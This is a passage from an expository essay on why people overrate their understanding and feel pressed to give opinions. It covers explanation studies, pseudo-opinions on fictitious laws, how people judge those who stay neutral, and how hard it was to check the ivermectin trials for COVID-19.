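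A second experiment compared explaining how a policy would work with listing reasons for one's position on it. Only explaining moderated people's views. A reason can be a value or a rule, so someone can defend a flat tax by saying that everyone should pay the same rate, without considering what would happen to government revenue. This may be part of why explaining seemed to have the opposite effect in the 1980 firefighter experiment, where people who had written about why bold firefighters do better tended to go on believing it. Those people only had to make a conclusion sound plausible, while Fernbach and colleagues' participants had to spell out the steps by which a policy would work. In a third experiment, people who had explained a policy donated less to advocacy groups.

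The moderation was small, and only 47 people explained a policy in the second experiment. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) registered their plans in advance and repeated that experiment twice, with 306 and 405 participants, and the third experiment once, with 343. Participants again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions did not become more moderate. Asking people to justify their views made those views stronger, as Crawford and Ruscio had expected from older research.

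FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a second failure to replicate the finding in its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, which is named after the original paper. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) ran a larger study with longer interventions in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*. They found that people who described their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions.

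Levy (2023), in *Too humble for words*, cites several other studies in which explaining did moderate people's views. He also describes a 2022 experiment by Steven Sloman, who worked on the original study, and Marc-Lluís Vives. Their participants found that they understood all four policies less well than they had thought. They became more moderate about cancelling student debt and capping drug prices, but not about background checks for gun buyers or the requirements for US citizenship.

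Sloman and Vives think that people judge the first two policies by their likely results and the other two by values they will not trade away. They suggest that Crawford and Ruscio found no moderation because the 2013 policies had since become matters of party loyalty. That may be right, but it would need separate evidence that opinions on policies such as a flat tax had hardened in those eight years. It also does not explain why Walker and colleagues' participants became more extreme. The original effect may also have been much smaller than it looked. Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, in *I Know That I Know Nothing*, hoped that the same exercise would make people less prejudiced against those who disagree with them, but their first experiment, with 296 people, did not support this.

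The evidence that felt understanding drops is therefore much stronger than the evidence that opinions change. Someone can admit that they don't know how a policy works and still support it as strongly as before.

Levy argues that this can be reasonable. Few people who support vaccination could explain how vaccines produce immunity, let alone how they are made, shipped and paid for. They support it because they trust people who can, so they learn nothing new about vaccination when they find that they can't explain it. Levy worries that people who lose confidence for this reason may give up justified beliefs. He thinks people who discover that their understanding is weak should reconsider the basis for their belief, and may find that it is good authority.

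The man who gave up chocolate can't explain how it would cause cancer, and he hasn't asked anyone who could, so his belief rests on a headline. His failure to explain it shows that he can't rely on his own grasp of the biology, though it doesn't show that he is wrong.

### A little practice

A little experience can make people worse judges of their own ability. In 2018 Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning published experiments in which people learned, case by case, to diagnose imaginary "zombie diseases" from their symptoms. Participants were not overconfident at the start. After a few cases their confidence jumped well above their accuracy, because they had quickly formed theories about which symptoms mattered, many of them wrong.

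Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, studied the effect of a few minutes' reading. They gave 86 American students descriptions of patients with illnesses such as measles, mumps or meningitis. The students saw each patient's symptoms in three successive sets. After each set, they chose one of four diagnoses and rated their confidence from 25% to 100%. One group had only these descriptions, another first studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes, and a third could consult the sheet throughout.

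People are well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy, so that, for example, the claims they hold with 70% confidence turn out true about 70% of the time. Nobody in this experiment was perfectly calibrated, but the students who had read the sheet for five minutes did worst. Averaged over the three sets of symptoms, their confidence was about 33 percentage points higher than their accuracy, compared with about 16 points for students with no sheet and 6 points for those who could keep consulting it.

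The students who had read for five minutes were also about 9 points less accurate than either other group. So more than half of their extra overconfidence, compared with students who had read nothing, came from making more mistakes, and the rest from feeling surer. Perhaps they half-remembered the sheet and matched symptoms to the wrong disease.

In the second part of the study, the students diagnosed new patients and could choose whether to see more symptoms. This time the three groups were about equally accurate, but the students who had read for five minutes were still the most overconfident. They were also the least curious, asking for more symptoms after the first set in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups.

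The groups had only 27 to 30 students each, and Hong and colleagues publicly recorded their hypotheses only after collecting the data. Students who could consult the sheet may not have learned any more than the others, so the experiment shows the benefit of keeping a good reference open rather than of expertise. But the result fits an older finding by Stuart Oskamp. As he gave clinicians more information about a single patient, their confidence rose a great deal, while their diagnoses improved only a little.

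These mistakes differ from the illusion of information adequacy because, in the first part of Hong and colleagues' study, every group of students saw the same symptoms. The groups differed in how well they thought they could interpret them.

### Are the least competent the most overconfident?

The Dunning–Kruger effect is a claim about low performers, though people often use the name for beginners' overconfidence. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave students tests of logic, grammar and humour and asked them how they thought they had done compared with others. On average, students in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of the students but thought they had done better than about 62%. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they would need to notice that they lack it. For example, a student who doesn't know the rules of grammar can't see their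 own grammatical errors.

Critics reply that much of this pattern would appear even if low performers knew themselves as well as everyone else did. Suppose 100 students take a test and then guess their rank by drawing numbered tickets from a hat, with 100 as the best. The true ranks of the bottom 25 average 13, but their tickets will average about 50, so they will overestimate themselves by about 37 places on average. The top 25 will underestimate themselves by about as much. If everyone also adds 10 places out of vanity, the bottom group will guess about 47 places too high and the top group about 27 too low. Kruger and Dunning also found that the best students underrated themselves by less than the worst overrated themselves.

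Everyone in the example has the same level of insight. The pattern is a form of regression to the mean. People chosen for an extreme score on one measure will usually be less extreme on another that is only loosely related to it. Real students' guesses have some connection to their scores, unlike guesses drawn from a hat, but the looser the connection, the stronger the effect. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, accept that regression produces part of the Dunning–Kruger pattern and note that researchers still disagree about how much.

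Research on political knowledge has also produced conflicting results. Alexander Hall and Kevin Smith of the University of Nebraska found little sign of the Dunning-Kruger effect in data from an introductory politics course, according to PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*. Another team asked 216 American adults 60 questions about politics and found that those who knew least overrated themselves most, as PsyPost's *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident* reports. Regression to the mean would produce the second result by itself if a study sorts people by their scores.

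Hong and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assigning students to groups at random instead of sorting them by how well they did. Their study is therefore better evidence that a little learning can make people overconfident than the Dunning–Kruger studies are evidence that incompetence makes people overconfident. Sanchez and Dunning also avoided the difficulty by following the same people as they practised.

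### Knowledge on a screen

People can also feel that they understand something because an explanation is easily available. In a study that Zemla and Corral describe, people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane felt more confident that they could land one safely. A professional pilot called the video "100% useless". In other research, people thought they understood a phenomenon better if they had heard that scientists understood it.

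Searching the internet seems to have a similar effect. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported that people who had looked up explanations online rated their own ability to explain things more highly than people who had not. This was true even of unrelated questions that they had not looked up, so they were not just counting what they had learned. Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh repeated the finding in 2023, and showed that people who had searched for an explanation rated themselves higher than people who had only read it. Something about finding the answer seems to make people feel that they already knew it. (Whether searching makes their answers more accurate is a separate question.)

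Evidence on longer-term effects is weaker. *Google effects on memory*, a meta-analysis of research up to June 2023, links frequent searching to changes in "cognitive self-esteem", or how highly people rate their own ability to think and remember. But people who search a lot may differ from others to begin with. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions* (2020) tested a related claim, that hard questions automatically make people think of the internet, and found no sign of it in a replication with 117 participants.

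Online videos may add to the problem because they are easy to follow. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (2022) suggests that viewers who understand what they see assume they also understand the mechanism behind it. Something similar could happen with a chatbot, which gives a fluent answer to the exact question someone asked. Shiffrin and colleagues conjecture that search engines and AI both contribute to illusions of understanding.

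People who learn from a chatbot's summary seem to have some idea of what they have missed. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) ran seven experiments, with more than 10,000 participants in total, in which people learned about a topic from either a chatbot's summary or ordinary web links and then wrote advice on it. Those who read the summary wrote shorter and less original advice, even when the same facts were available to both groups. They also said that their knowledge was shallower. But they may still have overestimated how much the summary had taught them.

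Anyone who has just read an answer can close it and try to write out the steps. This will expose some gaps, but a fluent explanation can still be wrong. Shiffrin and colleagues describe how Isaac Newton, in the 1690s, had to say which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but the reason he gave would have led to wrong answers if the problem had been slightly different. A harder test is to change a detail of the question and check whether the explanation still gives the right answer. Rozenblit and Keil's participants faced a similar test when they had to answer a new question about the mechanism after writing their explanations.

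## How far do other people push us into having opinions?

A woman who has just found that she can't explain how a flat tax works could keep quiet about it, but she may feel pressure to give an opinion when a pollster calls or her friends at dinner ask what she thinks. Researchers have studied this pressure by asking people for opinions they could not actually have, and by measuring what others think of someone who declines to give one.

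### Opinions on laws that do not exist

In 1980 the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues reported a survey about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law they had made up. About a third of the Americans they asked gave an opinion on it (Sturgis and Smith, 2010, *Fictitious issues revisited*). Researchers call such answers pseudo-opinions. When interviewers began by telling people they could say they had no opinion, only about one in ten gave an opinion. HuffPost's *Beware* reports lower figures for one of the experiments, where offering that choice cut the share from 24% to 4%.

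Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser got similar results in the same year with two real laws that almost nobody had heard of. In both sets of surveys, it seems more than two-thirds of the people who took a side would not have done so if declining had been easy. Schuman and Presser also looked into a well-known story that 70% of the public had once given a view on a "Metallic Metals Act", and concluded that it was apocryphal.

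Bishop and colleagues repeated their work in 1986. People with less education were more likely to take a side, and the researchers argued that people who know little about a subject are easier to confuse and pressure into answering. The difference disappeared when interviewers first offered "no opinion" as an answer. People who gave pseudo-opinions were also more likely to answer the other questions in the survey, so some of their answers on real issues may also have been unfounded.

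Sturgis and Smith tried the same thing in Britain in 2006. Interviewers asked people face to face about an invented Monetary Control Bill or an invented Agricultural Trade Bill, and only 15% and 11% respectively took a side. Between a fifth and a quarter chose another option, "neither support nor oppose". Sturgis and Smith think many of them did so to avoid admitting that they had never heard of the bill.

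Education made no difference in the British survey, but interest in politics did. On the agricultural bill, each step up the scale of self-reported interest multiplied the odds of taking a side by about 2.5, so someone with a 5% chance would have a 12% chance one step higher. The effect was stronger when interviewers asked about interest in politics before asking about the bill. Someone who has just claimed to follow politics closely may find it awkward to say they haven't heard of the bill. People who did better on a three-question politics quiz were less likely to take a side, though this was clear only for the agricultural bill. So people who wrongly think they are well informed may be the most likely to take a side.

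People take sides much more readily when they know which politicians support a proposal. In 2013 HuffPost and the polling company YouGov revived the Public Affairs Act in an online survey with "unsure" among the answers. When they said only that "some people" wanted to repeal it, 85% of respondents were unsure. When they told a second sample that President Obama wanted to repeal it, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When they told a third that Republicans in Congress wanted to, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans.

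A Republican who has disliked most of what Obama proposed has some reason to expect to dislike this too. But he is judging Obama and reporting it as a view about a law. HuffPost and YouGov also asked everyone what the act was about and suggested three possibilities, such as a limit on lavish fundraisers. Only 17% chose one of the three, and 64% were unsure, which suggests that some people had taken a side without any idea of what the law did.

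### Obliging the interviewer or guessing the meaning

Researchers have offered two main explanations of pseudo-opinions. Philip Converse studied how Americans' survey answers changed between 1956 and 1960. In the 1960s he thought that many people with no opinion choose an answer at random, because they want to do what the interview requires and not look ignorant. Schuman and Presser argued in 1980 that people guess what an unfamiliar law is about and then give their honest view of that.

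There is good evidence that people who give opinions on unfamiliar laws don't answer at random. Schuman and Presser's respondents made remarks that showed they had a particular law in mind, and people who trusted the government answered differently from people who did not. In Britain, Labour Party supporters were more likely than others to back the agricultural bill. Sturgis and Smith suggest that these supporters thought it was about aid and debt relief for poor countries, which was in the news at the time. This is a guess, because nobody asked them what they thought the bill was about.

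But the evidence goes against only Converse's account of how people pick an answer. He may still be right that they answer in the first place because they feel they should. The effects of offering a "no opinion" option and of asking about political interest first both support this. Someone can feel obliged to say something about the Agricultural Trade Bill and then make a sensible guess at what it is.

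Online surveys are a useful test because there is no interviewer to impress. *Using Fictitious Issues to Investigate Cognitive Processes in Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2019 online survey that asked 1,288 adults in Germany whether they viewed each of 14 organisations positively or negatively. Six of the organisations did not exist, including a "World Space Agency" and a "Coastal Aid Agency". Between 23% and 74% of people gave an opinion of these, depending on the name. So people will give opinions about things that don't exist even without an interviewer, although being asked for a verdict in a questionnaire may itself put some pressure on them.

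The researchers also recorded how long each person took over each question, without telling them. They reasoned that someone picking an answer at random would be quick, while someone working out what the Coastal Aid Agency might do would be slower. They found evidence that some people generally answered quickly about things they had never heard of, while others generally deliberated before giving an opinion. The method is rough, because a name can be so suggestive that a person guesses its meaning at once, but the results suggest that each explanation is right about some people.

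Answers that people guess in good faith can still mislead. A man who approves of the Coastal Aid Agency probably does approve of helping people on coasts, but a pollster will report his answer as an opinion about the agency, and his answer would change if the question hinted at something else. In *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, Best and McDermott found that most people knew little about a real law, the USA Patriot Act, and that their reported opinions of it varied greatly with the wording of the question and the answers on offer.

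Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, think such instability is normal. On their account, most people have no ready-made opinions as specific as the ones pollsters ask about. They have conflicting thoughts on most political issues, and they answer from whichever thoughts come to mind at the time. A person could give an answer on Monday that they would not have given on Tuesday. If they then repeat it to friends and think of reasons for it, it may become their opinion.

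### What other people think of those who decline

Saying "I'd rather not take sides" in an argument often makes others suspicious, even though it sounds safe. Silver and Shaw (2022) found this in eleven experiments with 4,383 people, reported in *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires*.

In one experiment, people read about a voter asking an elected representative whether the district should take down its Confederate statues. The representative replies that the issue is very complex and that she can't take a side at this time. Readers who had learned that most of her voters wanted the statues down guessed that she privately wanted to keep them, while those who had learned that most wanted to keep them guessed the opposite from the same reply. The readers seem to have reasoned that if she agreed with her voters she would have said so, since she would have lost nothing by it.

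This suspicion lowers trust. In another experiment, participants read about a businessman considering a run for office who was asked whether football players should be free to kneel during the national anthem. Among participants who shared his audience's view, those who read that he declined to take a side rated his trustworthiness 3.25 out of 7 on average, while those who read that he openly disagreed with the audience, and so with them, rated it 5.01. They were no more willing to vote for him when he declined to take a side than when he disagreed with them.

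Silver and Shaw then had 402 people state their view on gun ownership and choose a partner for a game played for real money, in which both players gain if both cooperate, but each can gain more by cheating the other. They chose between someone who had stated the opposite view and someone who had declined to state any, and 61% chose the one who disagreed with them. The result was weaker in an earlier experiment, in which people could not choose their partner. They cooperated with 73% of partners who disagreed with them and 71% of those who had declined to say, a difference small enough to be chance, compared with 90% of those who agreed.

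However, people do trust some of those who stay neutral. In one experiment, participants read about a businesswoman running for office who said at a rally that she couldn't take a side on border security. Some also learned that she later told her husband she had always been neutral on the issue. Their average trust in her was 5.02, compared with 3.04 among readers who knew only what she had said in public. It was about the same as among readers who were told she openly disagreed with them, and they were more willing to vote for her than either of the other groups. People also trusted a judge who called himself neutral more if he was about to retire than if he was about to seek re-election. So the suspicion is mainly about motives. In everyday conversation, though, people can rarely prove that their neutrality is sincere.

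Giving a reason for not taking sides helps. In another experiment, people imagined a new acquaintance who either gave a reason for not taking sides on gun control or disagreed with them. The table shows how they rated him for each reason and for disagreeing.

| What the acquaintance says | Trust (1–7) | Knowledge of the issue (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees openly | 5.29 | 4.19 |
| Declines, with no reason | 4.46 | 4.33 |
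| Declines, and avoids politics with friends | 4.80 | 4.10 |
| Declines, and sees good arguments on both sides | 4.97 | 4.69 |
| Declines, and doesn't know enough | 5.04 | 2.79 |

People trusted the acquaintance who said he didn't know enough almost as much as the one who disagreed, and the difference could be due to chance. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to hold back an opinion because they haven't understood the question. People did rate him as less informed about gun control (last column), but that may only be because he had just told them he didn't know enough.

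Few people seem to expect any of this. Silver and Shaw asked 495 people to imagine that they were up for promotion, needed their co-workers' trust and disagreed with them about a political issue. If a co-worker asked for their opinion, 63% said they would try to stay out of it. About half of the replies that avoided taking a side gave no reason, the least trusted approach in the table, and only 15% claimed ignorance. Three-quarters of all participants thought a short refusal would win more trust than an explanation.

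These people were hiding a disagreement, because the researchers had told them to imagine one. So an observer who suspected them would have been right.

### Neutrality from the inside and the outside

*Indifferent or Impartial?*, by Rachel Ruttan, Gabrielle Adams and Katherine DeCelles, reports eleven studies of what happens when people say they are neutral. Kelly (2026) summarises them in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*. In one study, 600 people read about a colleague who supported more immigration, opposed it or was neutral. They rated the neutral colleague's morals about as low as those of one who disagreed with them. According to Adams, people who claim neutrality hope to seem fair and avoid conflict, but others conclude that "you don't have a backbone".

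Yet people choose neutrality for themselves. Rotman Insights Hub's *The hidden risk of staying neutral* reports that 59% of people said they would claim to be neutral about affirmative action in a conversation at work, though only 23% were neutral in private. Most of about 100 public relations professionals also advised a client to claim neutrality when facing a question about safe injection sites, where people can use drugs under supervision.

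Even if all of the 23% who were neutral in private said so in public, they would make up only about 39% of those who claimed to be neutral, so an observer who doubted every such claim would be right more often than not. The numbers vary by topic, though. In a smaller study of 100 people about opening safe injection sites in their area, 31% would have claimed neutrality and 20% were neutral in private, so up to about two-thirds of the claims could have been true.

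Other people's evasions therefore make someone who really is undecided look evasive too, and that person may not notice. The supplement to *Indifferent or Impartial?* reports a study in which 400 people recalled a time when they or someone else had claimed to be neutral. Those recalling their own claim were more likely to put it down to indecision, and those recalling someone else's were more likely to put it down to strategy. People thought their own claims had been fairly convincing, with an average rating of 5.02 out of 7. When asked how neutral the other person had really felt, people gave an average rating of 4.05. Ruttan points out that people know what they are thinking when they claim to be neutral, but have to infer it when somebody else does.

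The two groups of researchers disagree about why neutrality is unpopular. Silver and Shaw think it looks like hidden opposition. Ruttan and colleagues asked people what they thought the neutral person really believed, and found that people still rated that person as less moral after accounting for these guesses. They think people also dislike neutrality because it looks like apathy or an attempt to please everyone. Both groups may be right, since Silver and Shaw mostly measured trust, while Ruttan and colleagues measured how moral people seem.

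The supplement also qualifies the main finding that neutral people do as badly as opponents, since they did somewhat better in several of the studies. In one, about 12% of people reacted with anger to a Facebook post about affirmative action when it contradicted their view, but fewer than 3% did when the post was neutral.

The penalty also depends on the topic. In a study of 605 people, each read about an acquaintance who supported, opposed or was neutral on either affirmative action or online courses. People rated a neutral acquaintance as less moral than one who agreed with them when the topic was affirmative action, but about equally moral when it was online courses. The sister who has no opinion about chocolate should therefore face less of a penalty, as few people think of chocolate and cancer as a moral issue. But technical questions can become moral ones. In April 2021 the researchers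 showed people with hiring experience a job application in which the candidate had marked how comfortable he was about having a COVID-19 vaccine. They were less keen to interview a neutral candidate than one who shared their view, and about as keen to interview him as one who held the opposite view.

People dislike some ways of holding back more than others. In a study set at work, people rated a colleague who opted out of the conversation as about as moral as one who agreed with them, and well above one who claimed to be neutral. In another, a colleague said he was neutral about a complaint of sexual harassment. People thought better of him when he said he didn't have enough information than when he said he couldn't decide, didn't care or feared the consequences of taking sides. They were also more likely to believe him when his reason was a lack of information than when it was fear of the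 consequences.

### Caring about a question without answering it

Julian Zlatev of Harvard Business School found that people trust others more when they care about an issue. Pacific Standard's *Political Passion Inspires Trust* describes his first study, in which 1,007 people judged an earlier participant who had said whether something such as abortion or capital punishment should be legal, and how much they cared about it. People gave higher integrity ratings to participants who agreed with them, and also to those who cared more, whether or not they agreed. Four further studies had the same result.

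The magazine concludes that it is better to speak your mind, but this doesn't follow. Everyone being judged in the first study had taken a side, so the study compares strong supporters and opponents with lukewarm ones. Someone can care a great deal about whether capital punishment deters murder and still not know the answer. Suspending judgement in this way is different from indifference, and Silver and Shaw's results suggest that people can tell the difference when they have enough information. Observers trusted the businesswoman more when they learned that she really was neutral, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they simply disliked indecision.

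Some people like neutrality for its own sake. In *The Preference for Attitude Neutrality*, Vaughan-Johnston, Fowlie and colleagues studied 1,873 people in all and developed a questionnaire that measures how far someone thinks neutral views are truer and more moral than other views. One item, which co-author Laura Wallace quotes in Emory Business' *The Hidden Costs of Staying Neutral*, is "There is something noble about remaining in the middle about controversial topics." People who score high tend to score low on intellectual humility, which includes recognising the limits of one's own view and being open to changing it. High scorers also found the same information more persuasive when the researchers labelled it neutral.

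These people may look restrained, but they have often reached a conclusion too early. The claim that the truth about a new tax lies somewhere in the middle needs support, and so does the claim that the evidence is balanced. Wallace's view of them is fairly harsh, but she says her team is also looking for their strengths. Early results suggest they may be better at recognising neutral emotions in other people.

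### The reward for sounding sure

Declining to answer puts people at a disadvantage, partly because those who do answer tend to gain by it. In 2012 Cameron Anderson and colleagues reported that confident people reached higher status in groups whether or not their ability justified their confidence. Listeners can immediately hear how sure a person sounds, but they may need a long time to check whether that person is right.

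The reward for confidence would be smaller if people lost it when they turned out to be wrong, but the evidence on this is mixed. In 2007 Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people judge witnesses in a trial. People found confident witnesses more credible at first. When a witness turned out to have made an error, though, it hurt their credibility more if they had been confident about it, and a less confident witness could then seem more credible. People seemed to be judging how well calibrated the witnesses were. But in three studies in 2013, Jessica Kennedy, Anderson and Don Moore found that group members still viewed someone positively after learning that the person had been overconfident.

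The difference may lie in what the listeners were doing. Someone judging a witness is looking for reasons to doubt them, while members of a group may like a colleague's confidence for other reasons, such as the energy it brings. In both cases, listeners found out about the mistake soon afterwards. Few people ever find out that a confident claim about a tax or a drug was wrong, because the effects may take years to appear and experts may still disagree about them. The man who told his sister that chocolate causes cancer probably won't lose any standing with her if he is wrong, but she would have noticed at once if he had said he didn't know.

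## How much work does it take to judge a technical question?

The man needed a few seconds to tell his sister that chocolate causes cancer. She would need much longer to check it, though it is hard to say how long, because people rarely publish a record of checking a claim from beginning to end. The dispute over ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms that many people took for COVID-19, is an exception, because doctors, amateurs and fraud investigators all showed their working, including their mistakes.

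### A drug that seemed to work

In November 2020 a team led by Ahmed Elgazzar, an emeritus professor at Benha University in Egypt, posted a preprint (a paper that no journal has yet reviewed) about a trial of 600 people. They reported that 2 of the 100 patients with severe COVID-19 who took ivermectin died, compared with 20 of the 100 who did not take it. About 30 other papers cited the trial, according to Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?* (2021). Pierre Kory, a critical care doctor, cited it in testimony to a US Senate committee.

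Other trials also suggested that ivermectin helped. In Bangladesh, 200 patients who took it with an antibiotic recovered in about 7 days on average, compared with 9 days for 200 who took a placebo. The first researchers to pool the trials in meta-analyses concluded that the drug saved lives. Someone who read all this in the spring of 2021 had good reason to think ivermectin worked. Regulators in the United States and Europe advised against using it, but they could easily have seemed overcautious.

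Then Jack Lawrence, a medical student, read Elgazzar's paper closely. Much of the introduction seemed to be copied from other texts with a few words changed. For example, "severe acute respiratory syndrome" had become "extreme intense respiratory syndrome". The team had put their data on a file-sharing site behind a paywall and a password. Lawrence paid, guessed the password, 1234, and sent the file to Nick Brown, who specialises in finding errors in numbers.

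Brown's *Some problems in the dataset of a large study of Ivermectin* (2021) describes blocks of patients whose records matched in column after column. In the group with severe disease who had not taken ivermectin, about 60 of the 100 records looked like copies, some with the same misspelling, "coguh". Elgazzar's team had reported four deaths among patients with milder disease who took the standard treatment, but the dataset showed none. Almost half of the patients who died did so before the trial's reported start date.

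Research Square, the site that hosted the preprint, withdrew it on 14 July 2021, eight months after it appeared. Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021) reports that another team announced they would retract and revise their meta-analysis. The epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz reran two meta-analyses without Elgazzar's trial and found no clear effect on severe disease. Kory's team replied that leaving the trial out barely changed their results. But *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* reports that they had also added three new studies and dropped another without saying so.

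The specialists who had pooled the trials were not simply careless. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* explains that the usual checks on a trial look for flaws in its design, so they would not reveal that the trial never took place.

### What was left after the fraud

In November 2021 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published *Ivermectin* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, reviewing 29 early studies listed on a website that promotes the drug. He rejected 13 of them, then dropped 5 more that Meyerowitz-Katz distrusted. Some of the studies had no proper control group. In one, the doctors had given ivermectin mostly to people without symptoms and compared them with people who were ill.

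The remaining 11 studies still leaned in ivermectin's favour. To test whether chance could explain this, Alexander calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. He got 0.15 when he used the most serious outcome in each study, such as death, and 0.04 when he used the outcome he thought most sensible. He later learned that he had used the wrong test and that the right one made the drug look clearly effective.

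Even so, he was 85–90% confident that ivermectin did not reduce deaths by a worthwhile amount, because he trusted the largest and most careful trials over the rest. In a trial in Brazil, 86 of 677 patients who took ivermectin were hospitalized, compared with 95 of 678 who took a placebo. He also thought a worm called *Strongyloides*, which many people in tropical countries carry, could explain some of the good results. Steroids, a common treatment for COVID-19, can let the worm multiply until it kills the patient. If ivermectin killed the worms, it could save lives in Bangladesh without affecting the virus. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* analyzed 12 trials with 3,901 patients, and the drug seemed to prevent deaths only where the worm was common.

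Alexandros Marinos, an entrepreneur, answered with a rebuttal in 21 parts. One of his objections was that worms usually take weeks to kill a patient, longer than most of the trials lasted. In Astral Codex Ten's *Response To Alexandros Contra Me On Ivermectin*, Alexander cut his confidence that worms had distorted some of the trials from 50% to about 35%, and put more weight on publication bias, the tendency of small studies with dull results to go unpublished. He also apologised to a team in Israel he had accused of burying a disappointing main result, because the result was positive and they had reported it in the abstract. He wrote, "Realistically, this project was outside my expertise and competence level".

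By then three more large trials, one in Malaysia and two in the United States, had found no effect, and Alexander was 95% confident. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) pooled 40 randomised trials with 23,243 people. Hospital patients who took ivermectin were 0.94 times as likely to die as those who did not, with a margin of error from 0.74 to 1.20. This rules out anything like the tenfold drop in deaths that Elgazzar's team reported, but not a small benefit.

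Expert opinion on ivermectin changed with the evidence. Alexander recalls that for a while most doctors and epidemiologists suspected the drug worked. Specialists in how the body absorbs drugs had a reason to doubt it earlier, because ivermectin stopped the virus in laboratory cells only at concentrations far above those safe for people. *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics* argues that some people treated weak trials as settling the matter while this problem remained unsolved.

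Marinos did not change his mind. When Alexander asked how likely ivermectin was to work, Marinos said he would bet even money that a large enough trial would find at least a 10% drop in deaths. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an article excerpted on Econlib, asked why Alexander had not endorsed the drug when his own pooled result favoured it. Critics who knew the studies well could reach the opposite conclusion from Alexander's without ignoring any of the studies.

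### Counting the hours

The table gives rough estimates of how long each part of the job would take one person. They are based on a reading speed of 240 words a minute, a paper length of about 5,000 words, and an hour to check a paper's methods.

| Task | Skills | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read Alexander's review (about 14,000 words) | Some familiarity with trials and statistics | 1 hour |
| Judge the 29 early studies | Knowing how randomisation, placebos and the choice of outcomes can go wrong | 10 hours to read, 30 to check |
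| Test whether a trial's data are genuine | Forensic statistics, and getting hold of the data | Hours to days per trial |
| Pool the results | Choosing comparable outcomes and the right test | Several days |
| Explain why the trials disagree | Parasitology, pharmacology and publication bias | Days to weeks |
| Find all the later trials | Searching medical databases | Over 30 hours |

The last figure comes from Wang and colleagues' search, which returned 1,950 documents. Sifting them at one a minute would take more than 30 hours, before anyone read a whole trial. Altogether the work would take at least two working weeks for someone who already had all the skills, which hardly anyone has. Lawrence needed Brown to analyse the data. Alexander has a medical degree and still chose the wrong test. Wang and colleagues had four people extracting data in two independent pairs, so that each pair could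 catch the other's mistakes.

### Why a convincing argument proves so little

Someone without the time or skills to check the evidence has to go by how good the arguments sound. On ivermectin, the drug's supporters had the better presentation. The website that Alexander used listed 30 studies in a table, with green boxes for the 26 that favoured ivermectin and red boxes for the rest. The site's creators took the most serious outcome from each study. In a small trial this might be one death against none, so a single patient could make the drug's benefit look enormous. Few visitors would have noticed this, and fewer could have judged how much it mattered.

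Scott Alexander had drawn a general lesson from experiences like this eight years before he wrote about ivermectin, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around a series of cosmic disasters, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth partly because he read other cranks, who were just as persuasive and contradicted each other. He concluded that a skilled writer could convince him of almost anything in a field he didn't know, so finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was true.

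A small calculation shows why. Suppose you give a strange theory a 10% chance of being true. A gifted advocate would persuade you 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. You read the advocate's book and it persuades you. The chance that the theory is true has gone up only from 10% to about 11%, however certain you feel. Alexander therefore thought that people who shrug off clever arguments they can't answer, and go on believing what most experts believe, are often behaving sensibly. (The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a related case against judging for oneself.)

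Alexander's later essays defend spending time on bad theories. Chris Kavanagh, a researcher and podcaster, had mocked him for writing 25,000 words on ivermectin. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander replied with another story from his youth, when he believed in a lost civilisation like Atlantis, partly because of underwater rock formations that looked like pyramids. He learned to scuba dive and saw them for himself. Sceptics told him there was no evidence and only stupid people believed such things, but none of them explained the rocks. He gave up the theory after about five years, partly because he had learned how natural processes can produce rocks that look man-made. He thinks someone who gets only insults from the experts' side may stop trusting experts altogether.

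He also thinks people need practice, since everyone has to form their own opinion at some point. Questions on which the experts agree are good to practise on because you can compare your answer with theirs.

Alexander's advice about whom to believe is the same in the 2013 essay and the later ones. In a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, he advises young people to trust experts over their own judgement "to a first approximation", and to put up with an awkward fact they can't explain until they learn more. He has changed his mind about whether to engage with a persuasive argument that you can't answer. In 2013 he thought most people did well to leave it alone, but he now thinks this leaves them defenceless, because expert support is easy to fake. His example is a *New York Times* article reporting that only 36% of economists supported school vouchers. Most readers would assume that the rest were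 opposed, but 19% were, and the others were unsure or had not answered.

Alexander's own record is mixed evidence that practice helps. He had made up his mind about ivermectin before he began the review. When he pooled the studies himself, the corrected result pointed the wrong way, and he reached the right answer by giving more weight to the large trials. On fluvoxamine, another existing drug that did well in early COVID-19 trials, he had no settled answer to check his own against. He told doctors to prescribe it, and later trials found no effect. Practice may still have taught him how studies mislead people, which is useful but far less than he would need to judge a new drug.

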